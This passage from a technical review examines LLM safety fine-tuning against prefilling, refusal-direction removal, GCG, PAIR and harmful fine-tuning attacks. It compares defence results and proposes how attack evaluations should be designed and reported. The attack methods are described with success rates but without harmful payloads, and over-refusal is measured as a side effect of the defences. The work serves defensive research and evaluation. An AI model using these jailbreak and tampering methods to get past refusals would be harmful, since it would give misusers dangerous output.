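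The effect on over-refusal is harder to interpret. On XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, the original model refused 40.9%, DOOR 40.7%, W-DOOR 44.0% and DPO 45.6%. The original model's rate is surprisingly high, because *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that a Llama 3 model of the same size complied with 98% of harmless XSTest prompts. Counting proper refusals of the unsafe prompts that XSTest includes for contrast would explain the discrepancy. The differences between methods are therefore more useful than the rates.

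Over ten passes through the data, W-DOOR training on Gemma-2-2B reduced both over-refusal on XSTest and the success of prefilling attacks. Most of the protection against prefilling appeared in the first pass, and the model apparently needed the later passes to learn which requests it should answer.

### Practising refusal with the refusal direction removed

Recovery training does little to defend against attacks on activations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which also trains the model against these attacks. It removes the refusal direction from the model's activations at random points during fine-tuning while still training the model to refuse, so the model must learn to refuse using other signals.

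The researchers estimate the direction once, before training. They make one random draw for each layer and another for each token in that layer, each with probability $p$. They remove the direction only if both draws succeed, which happens a quarter of the time when $p = 0.5$. The data include recovery examples with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

Their experiments on Llama-3-8B separate the effects of the two kinds of practice:

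| Training | Prefilling | GCG | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.8% | 24.0% | 92.5% |
| Standard refusal examples | 82.7% | 62.0% | 83.5% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Direction removal, no recovery examples | 83.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Each kind of training protects against the attack it imitates but hardly at all against the other attack. Only training that combined both worked well against GCG, which neither imitates directly. Further training on standard refusals was almost useless against prefilling, which supports the view that more such data won't make alignment deeper.

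The method was less successful on other models. The DeepRefusal version of Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers to 36.9% of requests after the refusal direction was removed. On Mistral-7B, an attack that hides the request in code succeeded 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5% before training.

More frequent removal also increased over-refusal. On a mixture of two over-refusal tests, Llama-3-8B refused 20.0% of harmless requests with recovery examples alone, 28.5% at $p = 0.5$, and 49.5% at $p = 1$. Xie and colleagues chose $p = 0.5$, which gave nearly all of the protection. Llama-3-8B's score for multi-turn conversation also fell, from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

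DeepRefusal trains against the loss of one direction, although later work found that refusal depends on several. Fail-closed training takes its name from systems that deny access when part of them breaks. It repeatedly finds the direction that currently controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. In round $k$ it removes all the directions found so far:

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

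The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. The method removes all $k$ directions because the model could return to using an older one if only the newest were removed. On harmless requests, the method removes nothing, and a second term keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's.

After ten rounds on Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a version that removed just the newest direction each round, removing all the directions at once raised it to 97%. That model had also acquired several directions that could each cause refusal, but they didn't work as backups for one another.

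Fail-closed training was intended for attacks in the prompt, and it did well against them. Across five models and six prompt attacks, its average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training, 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 11.1% for recovery training. The difference between fail-closed and latent adversarial training is within the margin of error.

Its results under prefilling vary by model. The average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, and the rate stayed at or below 5.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and both Gemma 2 models. For Llama-3-8B, it remained between 83.5% and 87.5%, close to the 83.7% that Xie and colleagues measured on the same model when they trained with direction removal but without recovery examples. Two separate studies suggest that, at least in this model, training with the refusal direction removed does little to stop it from continuing a harmful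 opening. This may be because most of a prefill's effect comes from the ordinary tendency to continue text, as Kwon found in small models. It is unclear why Gemma and Qwen behave differently.

Fail-closed training also protects less well when the attacker can make more attempts. In an attack that sends random respellings of the same request, the success rate against Llama-2-7B with this training was 8.4% after 1,200 attempts and 14.0% after 7,200. The undefended model answered 98.0% of the requests after 7,200 attempts.

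### When one study's defence fails in another

*Fail-Closed Alignment* also tested recovery training and DeepRefusal, and its figures for Llama-3-8B differ from those of Xie and colleagues. It tried to find the refusal direction in two ways, by averaging activations and by searching for the direction whose removal has the greatest effect.

| Training | Averaged direction removed | Optimised direction removed | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
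|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Recovery examples | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed training | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

For DeepRefusal, the attack success rate was 0.2% in the original study but 16.0% here, and the optimised search more than doubled the latter figure. Researchers who report that a model withstands removal of its refusal direction need to say how they searched for that direction.

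The result for recovery training changed the opposite way, from 77.7% in Xie and colleagues' test to 2.0%. A possible explanation is that this version of the model learned to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request, with or without the usual direction, since it refused about three quarters of the harmless prompts (last column). The version trained by Xie and colleagues refused far fewer harmless prompts, though on a different test, and it lost its refusals when the direction was removed.

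All four of these models answered more than 96% of a sample of everyday instructions, so ordinary requests don't reveal the problem. The XSTest figures come from only 50 prompts, so each prompt counts for two percentage points, but a gap between 26% and 92% is too large to be due to chance.

Results for representation rerouting under prefilling also differ between studies. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.6%, while Zhao and colleagues measured 33.8%. A generally weaker attack doesn't explain the low figure, because the original model was easier to attack in Xie and colleagues' study. The studies used different requests, prefills and judges, and no one has run the two setups side by side to find which difference matters.

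None of these studies used the wider range of prefills from the FAR.AI study. The developers of fail-closed training also did not try it on models that reason before they answer. They warn that these models may refuse through different internal mechanisms and that the method may not apply to them.

### The order and quality of the training examples

A change in the order of training examples can also help, without any new kind of example. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sort preference pairs from easy to hard for the particular model. They have the untrained model answer each request, then measure whether its answer is more similar to the safe answer or the harmful one:

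$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's own answer, and each $e$ is a list of numbers representing an answer's meaning. A high $m$ means the model already leans towards the safe answer, so the pair is easy.

Training then runs in three stages of increasing difficulty. Within a stage, step $t$ of $T$ draws only from the easiest fraction of the pairs,

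$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

where $c_0$ is the fraction available at the start. If $c_0$ is 0.1, about half the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage and 71% after half of it. New pairs arrive quickly at first and more slowly later, when they are harder.

At the end of each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model for DPO. This addresses the weakness that Zhao and colleagues identified, which is that DPO's training signal fades as the model moves away from its reference. Updating the reference restores the signal to its initial strength. In the training curves, the gap between safe and harmful answers does jump upwards at the stage boundaries.

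Across three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the curriculum reduced the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar requests by 13.6 percentage points and the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks, including prefilling, by 16.5 points. It also extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens, even though it used the ordinary DPO loss. Models trained with the curriculum on three quarters of the data were as safe as the baseline.

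All three models had their refusals removed by abliteration before training. This gives a clean comparison of training orders, but doesn't show how much a curriculum would help a model that already refuses well.

Kumar and colleagues also found that much public preference data is unsuitable for teaching refusal. They had GPT-4o-mini label the answers in two widely used datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the less harmful of two answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because annotators had rejected them for being unhelpful. A model trained on such pairs may learn to prefer a milder harmful answer or to avoid a safe one. They kept only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

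### Defences that run alongside the model

Some defences leave the weights unchanged and act while the model generates text. Refusal training has its strongest effect at the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Any-Depth Alignment inserts these tokens again partway through an answer, which gives the model another chance to refuse. In-context defences add sample conversations to the prompt that show the assistant refusing harmful requests, so that the model follows the pattern. The logit correction by Bach and colleagues and the early stopping by Park and colleagues also belong to this group.

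Run-time methods can be easy to add, and a hosting company can combine them with trained refusal. But Xie and colleagues point out that they add components and computation, and don't improve the model's own alignment.

These defences also depend on who runs the model. Any-Depth Alignment works only if the software inserts the extra tokens, and sample conversations help only if they are in the prompt. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without either defence. On a hosted service, a customer who can prefill an answer usually can't switch off the checks that the provider applies afterwards.

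These methods also risk over-refusal. Sample refusals can make a model turn down harmless requests that resemble the samples, and a model that repeatedly reconsiders its answer has more chances to stop a harmless one. If each check wrongly stopped 1% of harmless answers and the checks were independent, ten checks would stop almost 10%. However, the operator can adjust a run-time defence without retraining the model.

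### The case for removing the knowledge

All the training methods above make harmful answers less likely. Whether that is enough against someone with full control of decoding depends on what remains in the weights. Let $H$ be the set of all harmful answers to a request $x$. The probability of one such answer $h$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(H \mid x)\; P(h \mid x, H)$$

Refusal training lowers the first factor, the probability that the answer is harmful. The second factor is the probability of each particular answer, given that the answer is harmful. Suppose a correct set of instructions is nine times as likely as a plausible but wrong one. Training might make both a million times less likely without changing that ratio. An attacker who could restrict the model to harmful answers would still get the correct one 90% of the time.

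Real attacks such as prefills, grammars and steering only approximate that restriction, and a crude approximation can spoil the text. In published examples of the attack that suppresses refusal words, the undefended models' answers are full of misspellings and broken phrases. Training also changes the second factor to some extent, as when representation rerouting turns harmful answers into nonsense. So robust refusal training may make an attack much harder and lower the quality of the answers it produces, but it doesn't guarantee that a better attack won't recover that quality.

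This is a reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the model instead of training it to refuse. If the weights no longer distinguish correct instructions from wrong ones, an attacker who controls decoding can force an answer but can't rely on it being correct. Kuo and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

One objection to removing harmful knowledge from a model is that nobody yet has a dependable way to do it. The second term in DOOR's loss, a form of unlearning, lowers the probability of particular harmful texts. Zhao and colleagues say that it removes harmful knowledge, but they tested it by attacking the model's refusals. They didn't check whether the model could still answer factual questions on the dangerous subjects, or whether brief fine-tuning would bring the answers back, as it did for most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested.

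Another objection to removing dangerous knowledge from a model is that it overlaps with useful knowledge. A model that knows enough chemistry to explain why two household products must not be mixed also knows something about making a toxic gas. Developers could remove only narrow, specialised material, but a capable model might then work out some of the missing steps from what it still knows. Attackers can also supply the missing information by putting documents in the prompt or fine-tuning the model on them. But they would first have to find those documents, so removal would still deny help to people who lack the information.

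A more basic difficulty with removing knowledge from a model is that many harmful requests don't require special knowledge. Writing a fake news story, a threatening letter or a message that tricks someone into revealing a password takes general skill with language, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model. Removal could at best cover subjects such as weapons, where the facts themselves are hard to find.

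## What should a test of safety fine-tuning include?

Two studies of the same model found very different effects from prefilling, mainly because their tests differed. Kuo and colleagues prefilled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one generic phrase of agreement, and the attack success rate on BeaverTails rose only from 13% to 20%. Struppek and colleagues used 23 prefilling strategies with five variants each and obtained harmful answers to 98% of the ClearHarm requests. They had similar success with most large models. A useful test therefore has to control, or at least report, details such as which prefills it tries and which requests it uses.

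### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kuo and colleagues | Struppek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | BeaverTails | ClearHarm |
| Prefills per request | 1 | 115 |
| Judge | One classifier, yes or no | Two guard models that must agree |
| Success without a prefill | 13% | 67.0% in the best group of five tries, 93.3% in 115 tries |
| Success with a prefill | 20% | 93.3% for the best strategy, 98.3% for any strategy |

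Most of the gap between the two studies is present even without a prefill, when the model gave harmful answers to 13% of requests in one study and 67.0% in the other.

The number of tries explains part of this. If every BeaverTails request had the same 13% chance of a harmful answer, five independent tries would succeed on

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^5 \approx 50\%$$

of them. This is the most that five tries could be expected to give, because the figure falls when some requests are easier than others. Picking the best of 23 groups might add several points, but probably not enough to reach 67%.

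The choice of requests also affects the attack success rate. With the same model, judges and number of tries, the rate was 47.0% on StrongREJECT, 20 points lower than on ClearHarm. The judges are less likely to explain the difference between the studies, because requiring two guard models to agree should lower the success rate, but the study that required this had the higher rate.

Variety in the prefills explains much of the difference in how far the rate rose. The best strategy raised success by 26 points, while the generic phrase raised it by 7. Generic agreement was also among the weakest strategies on the larger models in the FAR.AI study, even with five variants. The study reports results by strategy only for the largest models, so it is unclear how well a generic phrase would have worked on this smaller Llama.

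Over 115 tries, however, repeating the request without a prefill did nearly as well as prefilling, so the 98% figure for this model is weak evidence about prefilling. Models that kept refusing without a prefill, such as the largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct, provide much better evidence.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that aren't comparable. *TamperBench* reports that research on tampering has the same problem because studies use different attacks, threat models and metrics.

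### Stating the threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker can change, what they know and how many tries they have. For an attack $A$ with $n$ tries on each request in a set $R$, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}(A,n) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\; \max_{i \le n} J(r, y_{r,i})$$

where $y_{r,i}$ is the model's answer to request $r$ on try $i$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A success rate means little unless the tester states $A$, $n$, $R$ and $J$.

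The threat model should also cover what the attacker knows. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its defence and try attacks on a private copy, so a tester should assume that the attacker knows the training method and design some attacks that use this knowledge. On a hosted service, the attacker may have to learn about the defence from a limited number of answers.

### Choosing the attacks

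A prefill test should use several kinds of opening, because different openings work on different requests. At a minimum, it should include generic agreement, agreement that names the subject, an opening that imitates an authority, the start of the requested answer, and text in the model's own reasoning style.

The openings should also vary in length. A test of recovery training should include openings longer than those the model practised on. Qi and colleagues' test did not. Struppek and colleagues list the effect of length as an open question, along with the effect of adding another prefill after the model has refused.

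For a reasoning model, the tester should prefill both the reasoning and the final answer. The attack's success rate can also depend on how the tester skips the reasoning. On GPT-OSS-120B, the best single strategy succeeded on 90.5% of the ClearHarm requests when the reasoning section was present but empty, and on 77.7% when the researchers left the section out.

At least one attack should push the model directly towards harmful content throughout the whole answer, as steering with a small unsafe model does. Suppressing refusal words tests whether the model can stay safe without its usual phrases, and a restrictive grammar tests whether it can stay safe when writing code. Neither pushes the model directly towards harmful content, so a model that has learned to give harmless answers on a related subject may pass both.

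A test that attacks a model's activations should include a search for the best edit. Brugere and colleagues scored answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence ART had an average harm score of 0.160 after an attacker removed one estimated direction. When an automated tool searched for the edit, the score rose to 0.598. The undefended model scored 0.801 and 0.847 on the same two attacks, so the simpler attack made ART look much stronger than it was.

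If the attacker can fine-tune the model, the test should include fine-tuning. *TamperBench* ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models and found that jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was usually the most severe. Defences added during alignment training mostly failed.

A test still needs input-side jailbreaks because they are the only attacks available to most users of a hosted model. An average over several jailbreaks can hide a serious weakness. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, six jailbreaks had an average success rate of 4.6% against the defended Gemma 2 9B, but the one that reorders the words in the request succeeded 21.5% of the time. None of the other five exceeded 3%. An attacker who can choose among jailbreaks will use the most effective one, so a report should give the worst result next to the average.

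Attacks can also be more effective together. Against a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with the SEAM defence, Kuo and colleagues had success rates of 17% with a generic prefill, 23% with abliteration and 75% with both. But adding the prefill lowered abliteration's success rate against the 8-billion-parameter version on AdvBench from 96% to 88%. A tester should therefore run each attack alone as well as in combination.

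A test should include attacks that were not used to train the defence, because otherwise it may only measure memorisation. The requests should also be split into separate sets for training the defence, choosing the attacker's settings, and measuring the result. Brugere and colleagues used an automatic check to confirm that no evaluation request appeared in any defence's training data or in the sets used to estimate refusal directions.

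The tester should then adapt the attack to the finished defence. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* did this with three of its six prompt attacks, running a new search against every defended model. One of them was PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. PAIR's highest success rate was 4.0% against models with fail-closed training, and between 17.5% and 31.5% against each of the four other defences. Testing only with prompts that had worked on the undefended model might not have revealed that difference.

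Developers of a defence may not think of the attack that breaks it, or may not want to choose it. An outside team can supply a hidden attack, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for Che and colleagues.

### Giving every condition the same number of tries

The condition without an attack needs as many tries per request as the attack, because extra tries alone raise the chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If each independent try has a 2% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in $n$ tries is $1 - 0.98^n$, or 9.6% for 5 tries and about 90% for 115. If a tester compared 115 prefilled answers with one ordinary answer per request, a prefill that had no effect would appear to raise the success rate from 2% to about 90%.

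Testers can't replace those extra tries with a calculation from the average for one try. In the example, every request has the same 2% chance of succeeding. If instead 2% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average for one try would also be 2%, but the rate would still be 2% after 115 tries.

Real models can be close to either case. Without a prefill, GLM-4.7 gave harmful answers to 15.6% of the ClearHarm requests in the best group of five tries. If the model were equally likely to answer every request, the rate would be about 3.3% per try and about 98% over 115 tries. The measured rate over 115 tries was 16.2%, so the model answered a small group of requests easily and almost never answered the others. For GPT-OSS-120B with an empty reasoning section, the rate roughly doubled over the same range, from 14.5% to 29.6%.

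A test must also try the same number of attack configurations on each model. Kuo and colleagues tried three strengths of abliteration at every layer, which gave 48 configurations for their smallest Llama model and 96 for the largest. On the SEAM versions of these models, the full search succeeded on 72% of AdvBench requests for the smallest and 96% for the largest. With 20 random configurations per model, the rates were 42% and 49%. Part of the larger model's apparent weakness may come from the extra tries.

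A curve showing success after 1, 5, 20 and 100 or more tries would give readers more information than a single number. The share of answers that were harmful is also worth reporting, because the attacker has to find the useful ones among the rest. At a 2% success rate, 115 tries produce an average of 2.3 harmful answers and about 113 others. An attacker who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one that sounds confident.

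### Scoring the answers

The judge should see the request and the text the model wrote, but not the prefill. If an attack inserts symbols or breaks up words, the tester should clean the text before judging it, as Struppek and colleagues did, so that formatting doesn't hide harmful content.

Grading responses on a scale works better than searching them for refusal phrases. Phrase matching counts an evasive or meaningless answer as a successful attack, and Brugere and colleagues note that earlier research has repeatedly found that it overstates attack success. On the FAR.AI study's scale, 1 means the model agreed to help but provided nothing useful, 3 means it gave specific information that advances the harmful goal, and 4 means it gave detailed instructions that are likely to work. The study set the threshold for a successful attack at 4.

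A test needs an explicit rule for scoring partial answers. If a model gives several useful steps and then refuses, the attacker already has those steps. The tester should score the harmful part and record the refusal separately. For a reasoning model, the tester should also score the reasoning separately from the final answer.

Judges can disagree widely about the same answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a prefill, the best group of five reached 69.3% under one of the FAR.AI judges, 98.9% under the other and 67.0% when both had to agree. The second judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it may have flagged many answers that gave little help. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on the definition of harm.

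Small error rates also matter more when there are many tries per request. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would flag at least one of 115 harmless answers for about 11% of requests. At an error rate of one in 100, that would rise to about 69%.

Judges can also repeat the same mistake. The FAR.AI judge flagged GPT-OSS-120B on 46.9% of requests over 115 tries without a prefill. The best group of five tries had already reached 46.4%, so the judge was repeatedly flagging answers to the same requests, and more tries would not have shown whether it was right.

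People need to check a sample of answers, including some the judge marked as safe, because checking only those it marked as harmful can't show how many harmful answers it missed. Checking whether technical instructions are correct requires experts and secure handling. Where that isn't possible, testers can measure accuracy on harmless questions of similar difficulty, as long as they don't present the result as proof that the harmful answers were correct.

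### How certain is the result?

Most of these tests use a few hundred requests. The best strategy for prefilling GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning succeeded on 31 of the 179 ClearHarm requests, or 17.3%. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is about 12.5% to 23.5%. If an attack failed on all 179 requests, a tester could be 95% confident only that its success rate on similar requests was below about 1.7%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take almost 3,000 requests without a success.

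*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses this problem for rare failures. It builds on earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. It also separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that more data can't. For example, testing thousands more requests with a generic prefill would give a very precise rate for that prefill but no information about a grammar attack.

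Extra tries on the same request cannot replace more requests. A hundred answers to one question about explosives show how the model handles that question, but may not show how it handles questions about malware. The confidence interval should therefore treat each request and all its answers as one unit.

When two defences face the same requests, the tester should compare them request by request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* resampled its prompts 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between defences each time. Fail-closed training had a success rate 0.44 points lower than latent adversarial training, but the 95% interval ran from 0.89 points lower to slightly higher. The interval accounts for the choice of prompts, but not for how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models.

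That variation can be large. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence with three random seeds and ran three of their attacks with three seeds each on every trained model. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA, a defence that disguises the activations that underlie refusal, had an overall score of 0.416 with a standard error of 0.197, so a single training run could have made it look quite good or very poor.

The results of Kuo and colleagues may show the same effect. Their tables report success rates of 23%, 38% and 43% for abliteration on BeaverTails against what appears to be the same small Llama model with SEAM, and they don't explain the difference. If it comes from separate training runs, one run is not enough to rank defences whose results differ by 10 or 20 points.

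### Separating safe models from broken ones

A model that answers every request with nonsense would pass any test that measured only harm. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined several measures in one score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\, \text{directness},\, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The last factor is the model's score on a general knowledge test relative to its score before the defence.

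A test of safety fine-tuning should measure usefulness as well as harm, because a ranking by harm alone can put a less useful model first. On Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA had a slightly better average harm score than INSEP (0.063 compared with 0.075), but it refused 33% of harmless requests, and only 53% of its answers were direct. Its overall score was 0.42, compared with 0.86 for INSEP.

A combined score doesn't show why a defence got its result, so a report should also give each part of the score. Testers should also check the settings of competing defences, since a new defence may look better than an old one mainly because its developers tuned only their own. Brugere and colleagues searched over 100 versions of several defences, and the score for representation rerouting rose from 0.459 with its default settings to 0.763 in the best version.

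Tests for over-refusal need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because testing only ordinary requests can miss the problem. Kuo and colleagues tested everyday instructions, and the 8-billion-parameter model with TAR refused only 2.4% of them. That figure doesn't show how often the model would refuse a harmless question about medicine doses or computer security.

The tester should also measure the model's ability while it is under attack, using tasks beyond multiple choice. Abliteration raised the TAR model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by one point, but its score for matching reference answers to ordinary instructions fell from 28.9 to 21.6. MMLU alone would not have shown this apparent loss in writing quality.

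### What did refusal training itself contribute?

A base model offers one comparison, because it has had no refusal training. These are the FAR.AI results on ClearHarm for three pairs of models, using five tries per request in every case:

| Model | No prefill, best group of five | Best prefill strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, base | 53.6% | 89.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chat | 23.5% | 91.1% |
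| Qwen3-14B, base | 33.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, chat, reasoning skipped | 3.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 42.5% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 67.0% | 93.3% |

Without a prefill, the chat versions of the first two models were much safer than their base versions, but a prefill removed this advantage. Refusal training seems to have contributed almost nothing to safety under the best prefill strategy.

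A base model is an imperfect comparison because it may fail to give useful instructions simply because it rambles. The smaller Llama's chat version gave more harmful answers than its base version even without a prefill, probably because chat training also teaches a model to give helpful, organised answers.

An abliterated copy avoids much of this problem because it keeps the rest of its chat training. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best general prefill strategy succeeded on 32.4% of requests, far below the abliterated copy's 78.2%, so the model's refusals still prevented many harmful answers. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the rates were 87.2% and 91.6%, so the model's refusals gave little protection against prefilling.

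But when the attacker adapted by tailoring the prefill and ending the reasoning early, the attack scored 83.8% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, slightly better than abliteration, so there is no sign that the model's refusals still helped.

### Which results should decide what

A company that hosts a closed model and one that releases its weights need to answer different questions.

| Test | Hosted service | Open-weight release |
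|---|---|---|
| Input-side jailbreaks | Always | Always |
| Prefilling | If customers can write the start of an answer | Always |
| Grammars and logit changes | For each control the service offers | Always |
| Activations and abliteration | As a stress test, or in case someone steals the weights | Always |
| Harmful fine-tuning | If customers can fine-tune the model | Always |
| Filters and monitoring | Together with the model, and without them | Not as a safeguard for downloaded copies |

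A company that hosts a model can use the results to decide which controls to offer customers. If prefilling gets the model to answer requests it should refuse, and few customers need it, the company can reject prefills. If customers need output in a fixed format, the company can test the grammars it permits and check every answer with a filter. Testing the model without its filters shows how much the service's safety depends on them.

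Good results against prefilling can't justify releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities if abliteration still works. The decision should depend mainly on what the model can do after a competent attacker has removed its refusals. Refusal tests are still useful because they show how easily a person with little skill could misuse the model. Companies that plan to host the model can also use them to decide which controls to withhold from users.

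A developer should set the thresholds before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could decide that a 20% attack success rate was acceptable because its model scored 19%. The right threshold depends on the harm. A 5% rate may be tolerable for insulting jokes but unacceptable for instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon.

### What developers report now

Published reports fall well short of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering evaluations. It identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only known model with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before its release. Developers may have run other tests without publishing them.

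These findings concern tampering such as fine-tuning, steering, model editing and pruning, so they don't show how many developers test prefilling. The FAR.AI study at least provides figures from outside the companies for models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

The results for gpt-oss show why one kind of test isn't enough. Fine-tuning tests can help a developer judge how dangerous the model might become if a determined attacker fine-tuned it, but they don't measure how easily an attacker can get a harmful answer from the original weights. The FAR.AI researchers later did this with only prefills and an empty reasoning stage.

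Tests may be missing partly for practical reasons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that there is little infrastructure for tampering evaluations, and that researchers don't yet know which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant. Developers could still state whether they tested each attack in the table above and, if so, what budget and judge they used. Marking an attack as untested would be more informative than saying only that the model passed safety testing.

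### Objections

Full testing takes a lot of computation. The FAR.AI design requires 115 prefilled and 115 ordinary answers to each of 179 requests, or 41,170 answers per model. If each were about 1,750 tokens long, the average for a harmful answer from GPT-OSS in that study, the model would write about 72 million tokens. Testing several stages of reasoning multiplies this total, and optimising prompts takes far more computation per request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* used half as many requests for GCG on its largest model because the attack took so long.

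A developer can save compute by starting with attacks that require little of it. If a short set of prefills already succeeds on 90% of requests, the developer has little need to search for a stronger attack. Only a developer who wants to claim that a model is robust needs to run the full test, which takes little compute compared with training a frontier model. Small research groups may be unable to afford the full test, but they can make narrower claims.

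A test should limit how much text the attacker supplies and measure the tries, skill and computation needed to get harmful output. If it checked only whether harmful text can appear, no model could pass, because an attacker with full control can force any text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it isn't clear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. If they can't, models will keep doing badly on the test, and developers should lean towards limiting what a released model knows or who can download it.

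Publishing the test in full could also help attackers, since detailed prefills, search settings and harmful answers might save them a lot of work. Developers could also train on the published attacks until the test no longer measured anything new. Testers can publish the types of attack, the budgets, the judge's instructions and the success rates, and give the rest only to auditors and other qualified researchers. Brugere and colleagues, for instance, released none of their attacked models.

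Withholding material makes results harder to check, so a second team with access to the withheld attacks should repeat at least part of the test, especially when the developer is using it to support a release. Leaving simple prefilling out of public reports would protect very little, since the method is well known and takes only a few lines of code.
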